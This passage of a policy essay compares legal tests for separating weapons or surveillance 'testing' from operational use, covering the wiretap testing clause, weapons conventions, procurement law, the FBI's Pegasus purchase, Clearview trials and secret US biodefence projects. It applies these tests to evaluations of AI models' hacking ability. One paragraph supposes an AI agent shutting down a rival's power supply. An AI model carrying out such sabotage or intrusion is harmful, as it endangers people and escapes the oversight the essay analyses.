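The clause remains in force. It appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1805*, which reproduces the Code as it stood in 2026, and Congress's 2024 amendments to the section concerned ordinary surveillance orders.

Like Biden's order, the clause depends on a stated purpose, but an inspector could check most of its conditions without guessing at anyone's motives. Access records would show who had opened a recording, and a search of the storage system would show whether it still existed. If section 2(l) of the order had contained the same conditions, the agent who copied a stranger's messages to try out the spyware would have broken several of them.

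Officials could still get around the clause. The same subsection allows untargeted surveillance for two other purposes, finding equipment that other people are using for illegal eavesdropping and training intelligence personnel. Officials searching for illegal equipment may use what they learn to enforce the wiretapping laws. Those running a training exercise must destroy what they pick up but have no ninety-day limit. A team with one receiver on one street could therefore choose among three sets of conditions by describing its work differently. It could also point the receiver at a building where only six people live and argue that it was not targeting any of them in particular. No judge would review either choice, because the Attorney General approves the procedures and any extension.

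Time limits on testing carry over only partly to AI models. A developer can enforce them on a model it hosts, but not once the government has the weights. Even if access ends on time, the evaluators keep what they have learned. If a ninety-day test finds a reusable way to break into a common product, the time limit does not stop the government from using that method afterward.

The destruction rule suits tests of radio receivers better than tests of hacking ability. A receiver test is meant to produce a measurement, such as the distance at which the receiver can pick up a signal, and nobody needs the intercepted conversations. When evaluators test a model's hacking ability, the most hazardous by-product may be a new exploit. They have to report the flaw before destroying the exploit, because otherwise the flaw would stay open for somebody else to find. Evaluators also need their logs to repeat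 a test on a later model and to investigate accidents. AISI could hardly have counted what its agents did in July if it had deleted the logs as each run ended.

A workable version for AI would therefore treat each kind of result differently. Scores can be public, while logs belong in a restricted archive with a deletion date. The agency should report an exploit to the software's maker, then delete it once users have the fix. The rule on disclosure needs less adaptation. If only test staff may open an exploit, operations officers cannot use it, whatever the agency's stated purpose. That rule works best where test staff and operators belong to different organisations.

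### Quantity and named sites

The same problem arises in arms control with substances that a country may need for its own protection. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to make, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Article I gives no figures, and the convention has no inspectors, so each state judges its own stocks. This has led to long disputes over biodefence work. Quantity is also a weak guide to danger for living agents, because a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single vial.

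Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention treats weapons and delivery equipment more strictly than germs and toxins themselves. It bans any that are designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes, with no exception for quantities kept for protection. A state that builds a delivery device to study it has to argue that the design had no hostile purpose, so the question again depends on what the state says it intended.

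The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons by purpose, and it adds numerical limits. Toxic chemicals count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while their types and quantities fit those purposes. Testing gas masks is a permitted purpose. For the most dangerous group of agents, which includes sarin, VX and sulphur mustard, a country may hold no more than one tonne of them at any time. It may make them for protective work at one small plant, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and at one other approved site, which may produce up to 10 kilograms a year. The country must declare both sites, and international inspectors visit them. It must also give 30 days' notice before sending any of these agents to another member country, which may not pass them on.

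These limits keep a stock for protective research far smaller than an arsenal. The United States declared roughly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined the convention. A permitted stock is still dangerous, since a tonne of sarin could kill thousands of people. The limits also make cheating detectable, because an inspector can compare what a plant has made with what it has used and what remains, and can ask about any shortfall.

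American procurement law uses quantity for a different purpose, to decide when the armed forces may skip the usual purchasing rules. Section 4023 of title 10 lets the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military departments buy what they consider "necessary for experimental or test purposes". Under the current text, given in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4023*, the usual rules apply only to quantities greater than necessary for prototyping, evaluation and similar work "or to provide a residual operational capability". The last phrase refers to equipment the forces can still use after a trial.

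The sentence on experimental purchases has two possible readings. The more natural one is that the armed forces may buy enough on experimental terms to keep a working stock when the trial ends. The other is that the usual purchasing rules apply again if the armed forces intend to keep such a stock. Congress added the phrase about keeping a stock in 2015, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Before that, the usual rules applied when the armed forces bought "in quantity". On the first reading, a purchase can be experimental on the day of the contract and operational a year later, and the section requires no new decision in between. The section covers only purchasing and does not authorize anyone to attack a target.

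The power has also become broader. The older text, in the U.S. Code's *Procurement for experimental purposes*, listed kinds of supplies, such as ordnance, telecommunications and aeronautical supplies. The current text refers generally to demonstrations, prototypes, products and auxiliary services, so it covers a software licence or access to a hosted AI model more clearly than the old list did.

Quantity is the legal test that applies least well to software. An experiment needs only one copy of a program, but that copy can be duplicated to supply a whole army. A limit on the number of copies would therefore permit almost any use, unless something also prevented the holder from making more.

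The nearest equivalent for AI models is a limit on computing power, which restricts how many copies can run at once. It would prevent an evaluator from turning a test into a campaign against thousands of networks, but not from breaking into one. An evaluator who can afford ten runs on AISI's Zero Energy range could also afford to attack at least one real network of similar difficulty.

Restricting a hazard to named sites carries over better to AI models, but it loses the check that makes it effective for chemicals, which is that inspectors can look for missing stock. A rule could require that a model's weights stay on particular machines, and an inspector could confirm that they were there. However, copying the weights leaves the original intact, so the inspector would find nothing missing. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of a second copy in network records and controls on the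 machines, which the holder usually runs. This strengthens the case for leaving the weights with the developer.

### Five hard cases

Each test sorts some activities well and others badly. In the table below, "pass" means the activity counts as testing. The table omits quantity because each case involves a single tool or model, so quantity does not help with any of them.

| Case | Consent of the target | Stated purpose | Duration | Custody | Fate of the results |
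|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency attacks its own network | Pass | Pass | Pass if the exercise has an end date | Pass if only testers see staff data | Pass if testers delete staff data |
| It attacks a vendor's product and keeps the exploit | Pass | Pass | Fail | Depends on who can open the exploit | Fail |
| It attacks a replica of a rival's network | Pass | Pass | Pass if it dismantles the replica | Fail if operators take part | Fail if operators receive the method |
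| It probes the rival's live network to "measure" a model | Fail | Pass | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass |
| Police test spyware on a consenting officer's phone, then demonstrate it to investigators | Pass | Pass, then doubtful | Pass if the licence ends with the test | Fail at the demonstration | Depends on what the investigators see and keep |

The tests all lead to the same conclusion only when the agency properly runs the exercise on its own network. Consent and stated purpose lead to opposite conclusions on the live network. In the other cases, both suggest that nothing is wrong, but the rules on custody and results point to a possible problem.

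A test that damages the agency's own property is still a test, not operational use. The engineers who wrecked the generator at Idaho National Laboratory were testing, because they targeted nobody outside the exercise. Consent is slightly more complicated on an office network, where the agency owns the computers but its staff use them. Biden's order refers to the consent of the "user, administrator, or owner". If any one of them can consent, an agency can let testers read its employees' messages, but if all of them must consent, almost no realistic exercise would qualify. A sensible agency would authorise the test, warn its staff that such tests happen and forbid testers to pass on what they read. Without that last rule, a manager could order a security test to investigate an employee.

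An agency that attacks its own copy of a vendor's product is testing it by any reasonable definition, since the attack involves nobody else's computer and finding flaws in products is a normal part of security work. Keeping the exploit needs a separate justification because it also works against the vendor's other customers. The purpose of the original test has no bearing on how long the agency should keep it. The agency may reasonably keep the exploit to check that the vendor's repair works, but after that it has no testing reason to do so. If the agency never tells the vendor about the flaw, this reason never runs out, so the rule needs a deadline for deciding whether to report it.

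The legal texts deal worst with tests on replicas. An agency that builds a copy of a foreign ministry's network and has a model attack it does not break into anyone's computer or read anyone's mail. It can truthfully call the work testing, though it may also be rehearsing an attack on the real network. A test can be part of an operation, as when Israel, according to a 2011 New York Times report, tried out Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, on similar machines at its Dimona nuclear complex before the attack.

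The treaties' idea of "types" is more useful here than consent. A generic company network, like AISI's Zero Energy range, is enough to measure a model's skill at attacking such networks. A replica of one rival's network, with the same software versions, account names and connections, measures much the same skill but also produces a route that may work on the real network the next day. An agency could argue that it wants a close copy to learn how an adversary would respond to an intrusion, or because real networks are messier than invented ones. Copying one of its own networks would address the second reason. If it insists on copying the rival's, people will probably ask who will receive the results.

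A rule based on stated purpose fails most clearly when the agency probes the rival's live network. If the tool were commercial spyware, section 2(l), read literally, would exempt the intrusion from the definition of operational use because the agency called it a test. The rival's defenders would see an attack and might retaliate, since they could not confirm that the attackers wanted only a test score and would have no reason to believe it. The surveillance act's testing clause would not help the agency, because it covers only surveillance that does not target particular people.

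An agency can test against human defenders by putting its own on a range, or by arranging an exercise with an ally that agrees to be the target. It therefore doesn't need to probe a live network without consent to get a realistic result, even if it would delete everything it collected. Realism is still a fair concern, since the Zero Energy runs had no defenders watching. The legal position also depends on who does the probing. The main federal law against hacking exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and CAISI is neither. The NSA may be able to enter the network lawfully under its intelligence powers, but it would then have no need to call the intrusion a test, and doing so would only obscure what it was doing.

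The word "probe" can also cover much less than an intrusion. An agency that checks which of the rival's servers answer a connection request has not gained access to their contents, so section 5(i) would not count this as operational use. The check might be the first step of an attack or a routine survey like those researchers run across the whole internet. The definition also fits sabotage poorly, because its drafters were concerned with spyware and listed taking content, recording and tracking. An AI agent that shut down a rival's power supply without copying anything would do far more harm, and a definition for AI models would have to cover it expressly.

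The police case begins as a proper test. The officer agrees to have the phone infected, and the testers learn whether the spyware works and what traces it leaves. But the phone also holds messages from relatives, colleagues and perhaps informants, and the officer cannot consent for them. A spare phone with invented messages would avoid this problem, although it might not show how the spyware behaves on a device in daily use.

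When the police demonstrate the tool to investigators, the audience changes and the purpose probably does too. Under a rule like the surveillance act's, the testers could not show investigators any real messages, because investigators are not test personnel. Invented messages would disclose nothing confidential, but the investigators would still learn what the tool could do for their open cases. The police could describe the demonstration as part of the evaluation, since the tool is not worth buying if investigators cannot operate it. Section 4023 includes "assessment of operational utility" among the reasons for buying on experimental terms. Biden's order would require a federal agency to obtain certification and give advance notice only for operational use, so the demonstration itself would require neither. A stricter rule would require the police to record a new purpose and get fresh approval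 before showing the tool to anyone who might want to use it.

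## How test purchases turn into operational use

An agency can buy a tool in good faith for testing and be using it on real targets a few years later. This is mission creep, the gradual expansion of a capability's use beyond the purpose for which the agency obtained it. It is hard to catch because it happens through small steps, each of which may be lawful and sensible, rather than one large decision.

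Mission creep differs from open acquisition for use, in which an agency buys a tool to use it and acknowledges doing so. People may object to the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of Paragon's Graphite, but it was open acquisition, not mission creep. When The New York Times reported in 2022 that the agency was using Graphite in operations overseas, the agency replied that it did so legally and only outside the United States, according to Middle East Eye's *US lawmakers press government for answers over use of Israeli spyware*.

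Mission creep also differs from a declared change of purpose. An agency that bought a tool for testing may decide to use it operationally, record the decision and get the approvals that the new purpose requires, such as the certification under Biden's order. The agency may then use the tool on the same targets as it would through mission creep, but a named official has approved that use and has to answer for it.

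### The usual steps

Mission creep tends to happen through some of these steps, in varying order:

1. *The evaluation asks "could we use this?"* A defensive study needs to know which phones the tool can break into and what traces it leaves. Once the study also covers possible use, the evaluators have to ask investigators what they need, and the investigators start planning around the tool.
2. *Lawyers draft guidance for use.* An agency should settle the law before it acts, so the drafting is responsible in itself. It also removes an obstacle, because an agency with finished guidance can start much sooner.
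3. *Money already spent becomes an argument for use.* The money is gone whatever the agency decides, so it should not affect the choice. But an official who has to defend the purchase will find a solved case more persuasive than a test report.
4. *The trial has no end date.* Somebody then has to decide to stop it, while nobody has to decide to continue.
5. *Another office borrows the tool.* The office that bought it may have accepted limits that the borrower never agreed to, or never heard of.

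### The FBI buys Pegasus

The FBI's dealings with NSO Group are the best-documented case, mainly because The New York Times sued for the records. NSO needs the Israeli government's approval to sell Pegasus abroad, so the FBI wrote to Israel's defence ministry in 2018. In the letter, an official in the operational technology division wrote that the bureau would use Pegasus "for the collection of data from mobile devices" to prevent and investigate crime and terrorism, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FBI told Israel it wanted Pegasus hacking tool for investigations*, a reprint of a Times article.

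The letter appears to undermine the FBI's later account that it bought Pegasus for testing. It also casts doubt on the idea that the bureau drifted from testing toward operational use, since it may have intended investigators to use Pegasus from the start. A more innocent explanation could be that the official was simply describing the use that Israel expected to approve. NSO says it sells Pegasus for use against criminals and terrorists, and an FBI spokeswoman said the bureau had "met requirements of the Israeli Export Control Agency".

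Accounts differ on the date and the price. The Times dates the purchase to 2018, while The Jerusalem Post, reporting testimony by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, gives 2019. Both could be right if the paperwork was done in late 2018 and delivery followed in 2019. The Times puts the total paid at about $5 million. A source who spoke to the Guardian said the first year cost about $5 million and a renewal another $4 million, according to Silicon UK's *FBI Admits Procurement Of NSO’s Pegasus For ‘Product Testing’*. In a letter to Wray published by the House Judiciary Committee (2022), two Republican members cited reports that the licence had been active for about two years. That makes a renewal likely but doesn't confirm its price. A court later let the government keep the contract documents secret.

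The FBI took unusual care over custody of Pegasus. According to the Guardian's source, it refused the sensors that let NSO know when a customer moves the equipment. It also refused to let NSO's engineers install the system or to connect the system to the bureau's own network. The two sides agreed to keep it in a large container. The bureau worried that data might leak to a foreign intelligence service, which was a sensible concern whether it meant to test Pegasus or use it.

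The Times found that the FBI tested the spyware at a secret site in New Jersey, but the Guardian's source said the bureau was "not even switching it on". The FBI discussed testing in internal emails, so the source's claim is probably not true of the whole period, though it could be true of the renewal year. Paying for a second year without using the tool would suggest that the trial had no firm end.

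### The Phantom demonstration

NSO had built Pegasus not to work on US phone numbers, so it was of limited use to an American police agency. NSO therefore demonstrated a second product, Phantom, to officials in Washington. Phantom could hack any US number, and Israel allowed NSO to sell it only to US government agencies. Gizmodo's *The FBI Reportedly Considered Buying Spyware That Could Hack Any Phone*, which summarises the Times' investigation, adds that the demonstration involved hacking a phone with an American number. That number later appeared in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, and WhatsApp's lawyers took it as proof that Pegasus could attack American phones.

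Lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department then debated for about two years whether Phantom would be lawful against targets in the United States. During that time NSO's engineers frequently asked FBI staff about technical details that could change the legal position. A seller who asks such questions can learn what troubles the lawyers and adjust the product to suit them. The FBI had moved from evaluating one tool to negotiating over another that was useful only for domestic operations.

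### The push for use, 2019 to 2021

The government described many of the internal records to the court to justify withholding them, so Judge Jed Rakoff's 2023 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Department of Justice*, outlines the FBI's discussions with dates. The Times of Israel's *FBI came close to deploying NSO’s spyware* adds details from the records the FBI released, and Gizmodo's *The FBI Came Very Close to Deploying Spyware for Domestic Surveillance* gives the length of the March 2021 memorandum.

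| Date | What officials did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | An employee wrote about testing the tool for possible use in criminal investigations and listed problems to solve first |
| September–October 2020 | FBI officials prepared slides on the risks and advantages of using it and the steps to take before deciding |
| 28 October 2020 | Staff held three meetings about possible use in criminal investigations |
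| January 2021 | Staff exchanged recommendations, plans and details of the intermediate approvals they would need |
| 29 March 2021 | The Criminal Investigative Division circulated a 25-page memorandum that supported use "under certain specific conditions" and proposed guidance for prosecutors |
| 11 May 2021 | Staff proposed guidelines for use that mentioned specific cases under investigation, and prepared a briefing for the director |
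| 22 July 2021 | A senior official told the Science and Technology Branch to stop all work on using the tool |

The guidance for prosecutors covered how they would have to disclose the hacking in criminal cases. A defendant can challenge evidence only after learning how the police got it, so an agency would need such rules to use Pegasus lawfully in investigations, but not to protect its own phones. The proposed guidelines of May 2021 are stronger evidence of intent, because they were written with particular investigations in mind.

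The memorandum in favour of use came from the Criminal Investigative Division, while the official who had explained the purchase to Israel worked in the operational technology division. The tool bought by the bureau's technical staff now also had supporters among the staff who investigated crimes. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because encrypted phones do block investigations and the bureau had already paid for a tool that might get around the problem.

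### What the FBI told Congress

The FBI told Congress less about Pegasus than it had discussed internally. In a closed hearing in December 2021, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Christopher Wray about NSO's products. According to Engadget's *FBI reportedly considered using Pegasus spyware in criminal investigations*, Wray answered that the bureau had not used them to target anyone but had acquired some for research and development, "to be able to figure out how bad guys could use it, for example". He did not mention in that answer that an FBI division had, earlier that year, recommended using Pegasus.

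The bureau became more open after the Times revealed the purchase in January 2022. In a statement that February, quoted in SecurityWeek's *FBI Confirms It Bought Spyware From Israel’s NSO Group*, the bureau said it had bought a limited licence "for product testing and evaluation only", but also acknowledged an interest in "a potential legal use". At a public hearing in March, Wray gave both reasons and called the security concerns the more important one.

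The New York Times had to sue to get the records. Judge Rakoff ordered the government to finish handing them over by 31 August 2022 and warned that he would presume any delay to be contempt of court (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, *The New York Times Company v. United States Department of Justice*, 2022). In an October brief, government lawyers wrote that the FBI might still "test, evaluate and potentially deploy other similar tools". The Times published its findings from the heavily redacted documents in November. A source then told Fox News that the bureau had committed not to use Pegasus itself (Hagstrom and Turner, *FBI vows not to use Pegasus spyware after grilling from Capitol Hill*, 2022).

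The FBI's main claim, that it had not used NSO's technology in any criminal investigation, has held up. Rakoff, who reviewed classified evidence as well as the public filings, wrote the same in 2023. The FBI also says that its licence has lapsed and the software no longer works, although the House members cited a report that it had kept the hardware. An agency can reasonably study a tool's legality before deciding whether to use it, and the FBI decided against using Pegasus. Critics would have had a much stronger case if the bureau had deployed it before asking its lawyers.

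The defensive purpose is harder to confirm. Ron Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, questioned paying NSO millions of dollars to keep up with surveillance technology that outside researchers had already studied at length. A defensive buyer would also be expected to warn other agencies about what it found. Pegasus later turned up on State Department employees' phones. Sen. Ron Wyden asked whether the FBI had ever alerted the department, and whether it had submitted NSO's exploits to the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose (*Wyden Calls for Transparency on Government Hacking of Americans’ Devices*, 2022). If the FBI had done either, that would support its account better than anything it has published.

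### What stopped the FBI

The timing suggests that publicity strongly influenced the decision to stop. On 18 July 2021 a group of news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project, an investigation into how governments had used the spyware against journalists and activists. Between 20 and 22 July, FBI staff were still exchanging recommendations on whether to proceed, and the order to stop came on the 22nd. Wray testified in 2022 that the bureau had decided "even before the current brouhaha". That is true if he meant the sanctions and news stories in the months before he testified, but not if he meant the Pegasus Project.

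Evidence of abuse alone did not prevent the push to deploy NSO's spyware. The push began after WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 and Reuters had reported in January 2020 that the FBI was itself investigating the spyware's use in hacks.

A legal obstacle may also have contributed. Wyden asked the FBI whether it had concluded that the law would rule out such tools in future, and the bureau has not published any such conclusion. Its lawyers later referred to deploying similar tools, so a general legal bar is unlikely, but there could have been a legal problem specific to Pegasus or Phantom.

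The approval process probably did more to prevent the use of Pegasus than any rule against it. Staff needed several approvals, so a proposal discussed in meetings in October 2020 was still undecided nine months later. If the Criminal Investigative Division could have approved Pegasus alone, it might well have been using the tool by the time the scandal broke. Even if the "limited licence" for testing was as strict as the FBI described, it did not stop officials from planning operational use for most of a year.

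The order to stop also left gaps. In November 2021 a contractor, Riva Networks, completed a deal with NSO for another product, Landmark, which locates phones. The FBI had given Riva several Mexican numbers that it believed drug dealers and fugitives were using. Riva was using Landmark to find them, but the FBI thought it was using a tool of its own, according to 9to5Mac. After the bureau discovered this in April 2023, it concluded that Riva had misled it, and Wray ended the contract, NCJA reported. The bureau had previously authorised Riva to buy a different NSO tool. Even by the FBI's own account, its contractor began using an NSO product operationally on its behalf after the bureau had decided against using Pegasus, because nobody was checking which tools the contractor used.

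### ICE and Paragon

ICE was open, at least within the government, about buying Paragon's product for operational use. The Biden administration's pause, a formal check on the purchase, held up the contract for most of a year but did little to inform the public. A procurement notice of 20 January 2026 closed out the contract, and Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) concludes that nobody outside the government knows whether ICE ever used the product.

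CyberScoop took ICE's letter of 1 April 2026 as confirmation that the agency was using Graphite, Paragon's spyware, but Lyons did not name a tool. The Department of Homeland Security says it has not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc." Paragon's new American owner has merged it with REDLattice, so the same product could now be on sale under a different name or through a reseller. NPR found no contract between ICE and REDLattice on federal procurement websites. ICE may therefore have stopped using Graphite, switched to a competitor or kept access through a third party.

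The contract might settle some of this. 404 Media, a technology news site, asked for the records in October 2024 and sued in September 2025. ICE identified 673 pages that might be relevant and initially released 77 of them, heavily redacted.

The list of targets for a tool bought for operations can also grow. Lyons approved spyware for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. In May 2026 the administration published a counterterrorism strategy that also covers "violent left-wing extremists", and Representative Summer Lee asked whether officials could use the spyware against anyone who opposes the president's policies. There is no public evidence that they have. Lyons's approval refers to foreign organisations, which should exclude domestic protesters, but members of Congress have not seen the rules that would enforce that limit.

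Representative Greg Casar joined Wyden in asking Congress's audit office for a review, according to *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans* (Starks, 2026). The review would cover the FBI, ICE's investigators, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service. SC Media reported that it would also examine what agencies tell judges about hacking tools when they apply for warrants.

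### Location records and facial recognition

One NSA test on Americans' data apparently did not lead to operational use. In October 2013 Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the NSA had received samples of phone-location records in 2010 and 2011 to see whether its systems could handle the format. He said the agency had used the samples for nothing else and that intelligence analysts never had access to them.

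An NSA memo to Senate Intelligence Committee staff, declassified the following month, suggests the test was less contained than it seemed. The Justice Department had advised that an existing court order for telephone records already covered the samples, and the NSA was considering collecting location records under the same order in the near future. On the government's reading, the agency would therefore have needed no new order to move from samples to routine collection. It did not take that step, but the public has only the agency's own statement that the samples stayed with the testers.

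The Department of Homeland Security has bought location data that brokers collect from ordinary phone apps. With this data, an agency can follow a phone without a warrant or hacking. In emails that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2022, a departmental privacy official noted that the research directorate appeared to have bought access to one broker's data without an approved privacy review. Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service also bought such data.

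In September 2023 the department's inspector general reported that those three agencies bought and used the data without the privacy assessments that the law required. One employee had used it to track coworkers. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, and ICE refused because the data was useful to its investigations. The report shows that the department skipped the review that would have required someone to state the data's purpose, so a change of purpose could have passed unnoticed. It does not establish that these operations grew out of a research purchase, since the agencies also bought data directly for their own work.

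Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition based on photographs collected from the internet, gave free trial accounts to individual police officers, often without their chiefs' knowledge. These trials were almost indistinguishable from operational use, because officers could hardly judge the product without a face to search for, and the faces they had were from open cases. Toronto detectives uploaded more than 2,800 photographs in 84 criminal investigations before their chief ordered them to stop in February 2020, according to the force's internal review.

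In 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner examined the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which had said it used Clearview mainly to identify and rescue child victims of sexual abuse. The commissioner found that only about 6 per cent of the force's searches appeared to serve that purpose, and the force could not account for about 85 per cent. The trial was operational use from the first search. Testing the product on volunteers' photographs would have shown how accurate it was without putting anyone under investigation.

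### A trial that ended cleanly

Orlando, Florida, ran its trial of Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, in roughly that way. Police tried to match faces in live camera footage to photographs of officers who had volunteered, and the city said it used no images of the public for the matching. The city ended the trial in July 2019, after about fifteen months and two rounds of testing. Officials told the city council that they lacked the resources to make noticeable progress in setting up the system.

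Using volunteers limited the harm the trial could do while it lasted, and the council received written notice that it had ended. But the software never worked well enough in that trial to tempt anyone to use it operationally. Pegasus did work, and the FBI spent nine months considering how to use it on suspects.

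## Making biological threats in order to study them

The FBI bought Pegasus ready-made, but biodefence agencies often cannot buy the weapon they fear, because it belongs to an enemy or does not exist yet, so they sometimes make it themselves. This practice, called threat characterisation or threat assessment, involves making or altering a pathogen, or building part of a weapon, to learn what an enemy could do with it.

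Most biodefence work, such as detectors, air filters and better hospital training, protects people without creating new biological threats. Some threat assessment is done entirely on computers. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated smallpox attacks on a large city, and Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* credits such simulations with focusing the debate over whether to vaccinate everybody or only selected groups.

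In disputes over this laboratory work, much depends on whether the laboratory copies a threat that somebody has already made or invents one to see if it is possible. In 2004 Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a threat analysis programme at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that his staff would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might have to recreate an enhanced germ if reliable information showed that somebody else had made it. Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that scientists who invent threats tend to assume an enemy would solve a problem the way they would, so they may prepare a defence against a weapon that nobody was going to build.

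### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that the United States had been secretly imitating the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal, and described three projects.

| Project | Who ran it | What it involved | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | Battelle, a nonprofit research contractor, for the CIA | Copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that a warhead scatters, filled with harmless bacteria | To learn how well the design spread its contents |
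| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department | A small production plant made from commercial parts, which turned out two pounds of harmless bacteria | To learn whether terrorists could build an anthrax plant unnoticed |
| Jefferson, early 2001 | The Defense Intelligence Agency | A copy of an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997 | To learn whether the American vaccine still worked against it |

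Enemark cautions that almost everything the public knows about the projects comes from those three journalists. Accounts also differ on whether the agency reproduced the strain in Jefferson. Enemark writes as though it had, while Tucker calls the project a plan, and on the day of the report the Pentagon said the agency was still studying whether it could be done.

The Bush administration, which had inherited the first two projects from the Clinton administration, maintained that all three complied with the Biological Weapons Convention because their intent was defensive. RFE/RL (2001) reported that White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said the work was fully in accord with international agreements. Several international lawyers disagreed.

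### The case for lawful defence

Jefferson is the easiest of the three to defend. Russian scientists had published a paper on an anthrax strain that killed hamsters protected by Russia's standard vaccine. Russia refused to share the strain, so the United States had to copy it to test its own vaccine, or go on not knowing whether American soldiers had any protection against it. Officials also planned to make a gram or less, mindful of the convention's limits on quantity. Enemark thinks the fairer reading is that the project was permissible, though he still has some doubts about any military effort to make anthrax resistant to a vaccine.

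Supporters of Bacchus can point out that its product could not give anyone anthrax. The project also tested whether intelligence agencies could detect such a plant, which they needed to know because if they missed one built by their own government, they would probably miss one elsewhere.

Earlier American policy also gave the projects some support. When President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, allowed research into offensive aspects of germs where this was necessary to decide on defences. The federal law against biological weapons exempts even delivery systems held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Enemark suggests this exemption may have led officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate. Before the bomblet tests, some government lawyers advised that the work was lawful as long as nobody intended to use the results offensively.

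### The case that they crossed the line

Other officials objected to Clear Vision at the time on the grounds that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". The convention's text supports their objection, because its exception for protective work covers germs and toxins but not the devices that deliver them. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle used to stir paint, which is still designed to fire bullets even though its owner's intentions are peaceful. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the convention, has said that its drafters intended this distinction. If states could build delivery devices for defence, each could assemble all the parts of a weapon and claim they were for research.

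This argument is stronger than the government's, because an exemption in domestic law does not change what a country owes to other members of a treaty. Bacchus is less clear, because the convention also bans equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, but a plant for growing bacteria has many innocent uses.

A further dispute began in 2004 over the work planned for a biodefence centre that the Department of Homeland Security was setting up at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the army's main site for such research. The centre's deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, summed up the tasks of threat assessment in a talk as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leonard responded in a commentary, *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, with Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, and Richard Spertzel, who had led the United Nations' biological inspections in Iraq.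 They argued that much of the planned work might amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way.

Korch's list could equally be the work plan of an offensive programme. In 1989 the commander of the army's infectious disease institute had told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. The centre now proposed to work on several of those subjects. Parker's assurance would rule out most of the worrying experiments, but outsiders could not check whether his staff kept to it, or whether the intelligence used to justify an exception was reliable.

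States have trouble telling defensive from offensive work in biology because both require knowing how a germ infects people, how it survives in air and which drugs it resists. Governments therefore tend to judge rivals by what they can do. In 2005 the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, and pointed to published Chinese studies of how bacteria behave in aerosols. Enemark regards this as a double standard. Tucker similarly argues that if Iran had run the three projects in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

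Secrecy made the problem worse. Members of the convention exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work, but the United States had left the three projects out of its declarations. Weeks before the disclosure, it had also rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because inspectors might see classified threat assessment work.

The foreign response was milder than the critics' argument might suggest. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports little reaction, although the Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament group, lists an Associated Press story headlined "US anthrax plan worries Russians". Tucker warns of a biological arms race but names no state that started a weapons programme because of American threat assessment. His prediction is plausible but would be hard to confirm because such programmes are secret.

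### Anthrax from defensive laboratories

Critics of biodefence also worry that dangerous material will get out of the laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the three projects became public, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Tucker, writing while the case was still open, thought the powder was refined enough to suggest someone with experience inside the biodefence programme.

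In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. He had killed himself the week before, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The scientific case depended on a flask of spores that Ivins controlled, which shared rare genetic variants with the spores in the letters. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, including his unusual hours alone in the laboratory before the mailings.

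Doubts remain for several reasons. More than a hundred people had access to the flask or to spores taken from it, and the public has to accept the FBI's word that it ruled out the others. In 2011 a National Research Council committee, in a review the FBI had requested, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it alone. Congress's audit office later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The investigators had also spent years pursuing another former army scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

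If the FBI was right about Ivins, both the anthrax and the attacker came from a defensive programme. Even if it was wrong, a defensive laboratory is still the most likely source, because the letters contained a strain that such laboratories used to test vaccines. Ivins's laboratory kept its spores for that plainly defensive purpose, and his work did not involve making new threats in order to study them.

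The government expanded biodefence in response to the letters. It spent $414 million on civilian programmes in 2001 and requested $7.6 billion for 2005. By June 2004, more than 11,000 people at over 300 facilities had permission to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. Tucker pointed out that an insider can carry a culture out in a small plastic vial. Background checks reduce the risk of such theft, but it still grows with the number of people who have access.

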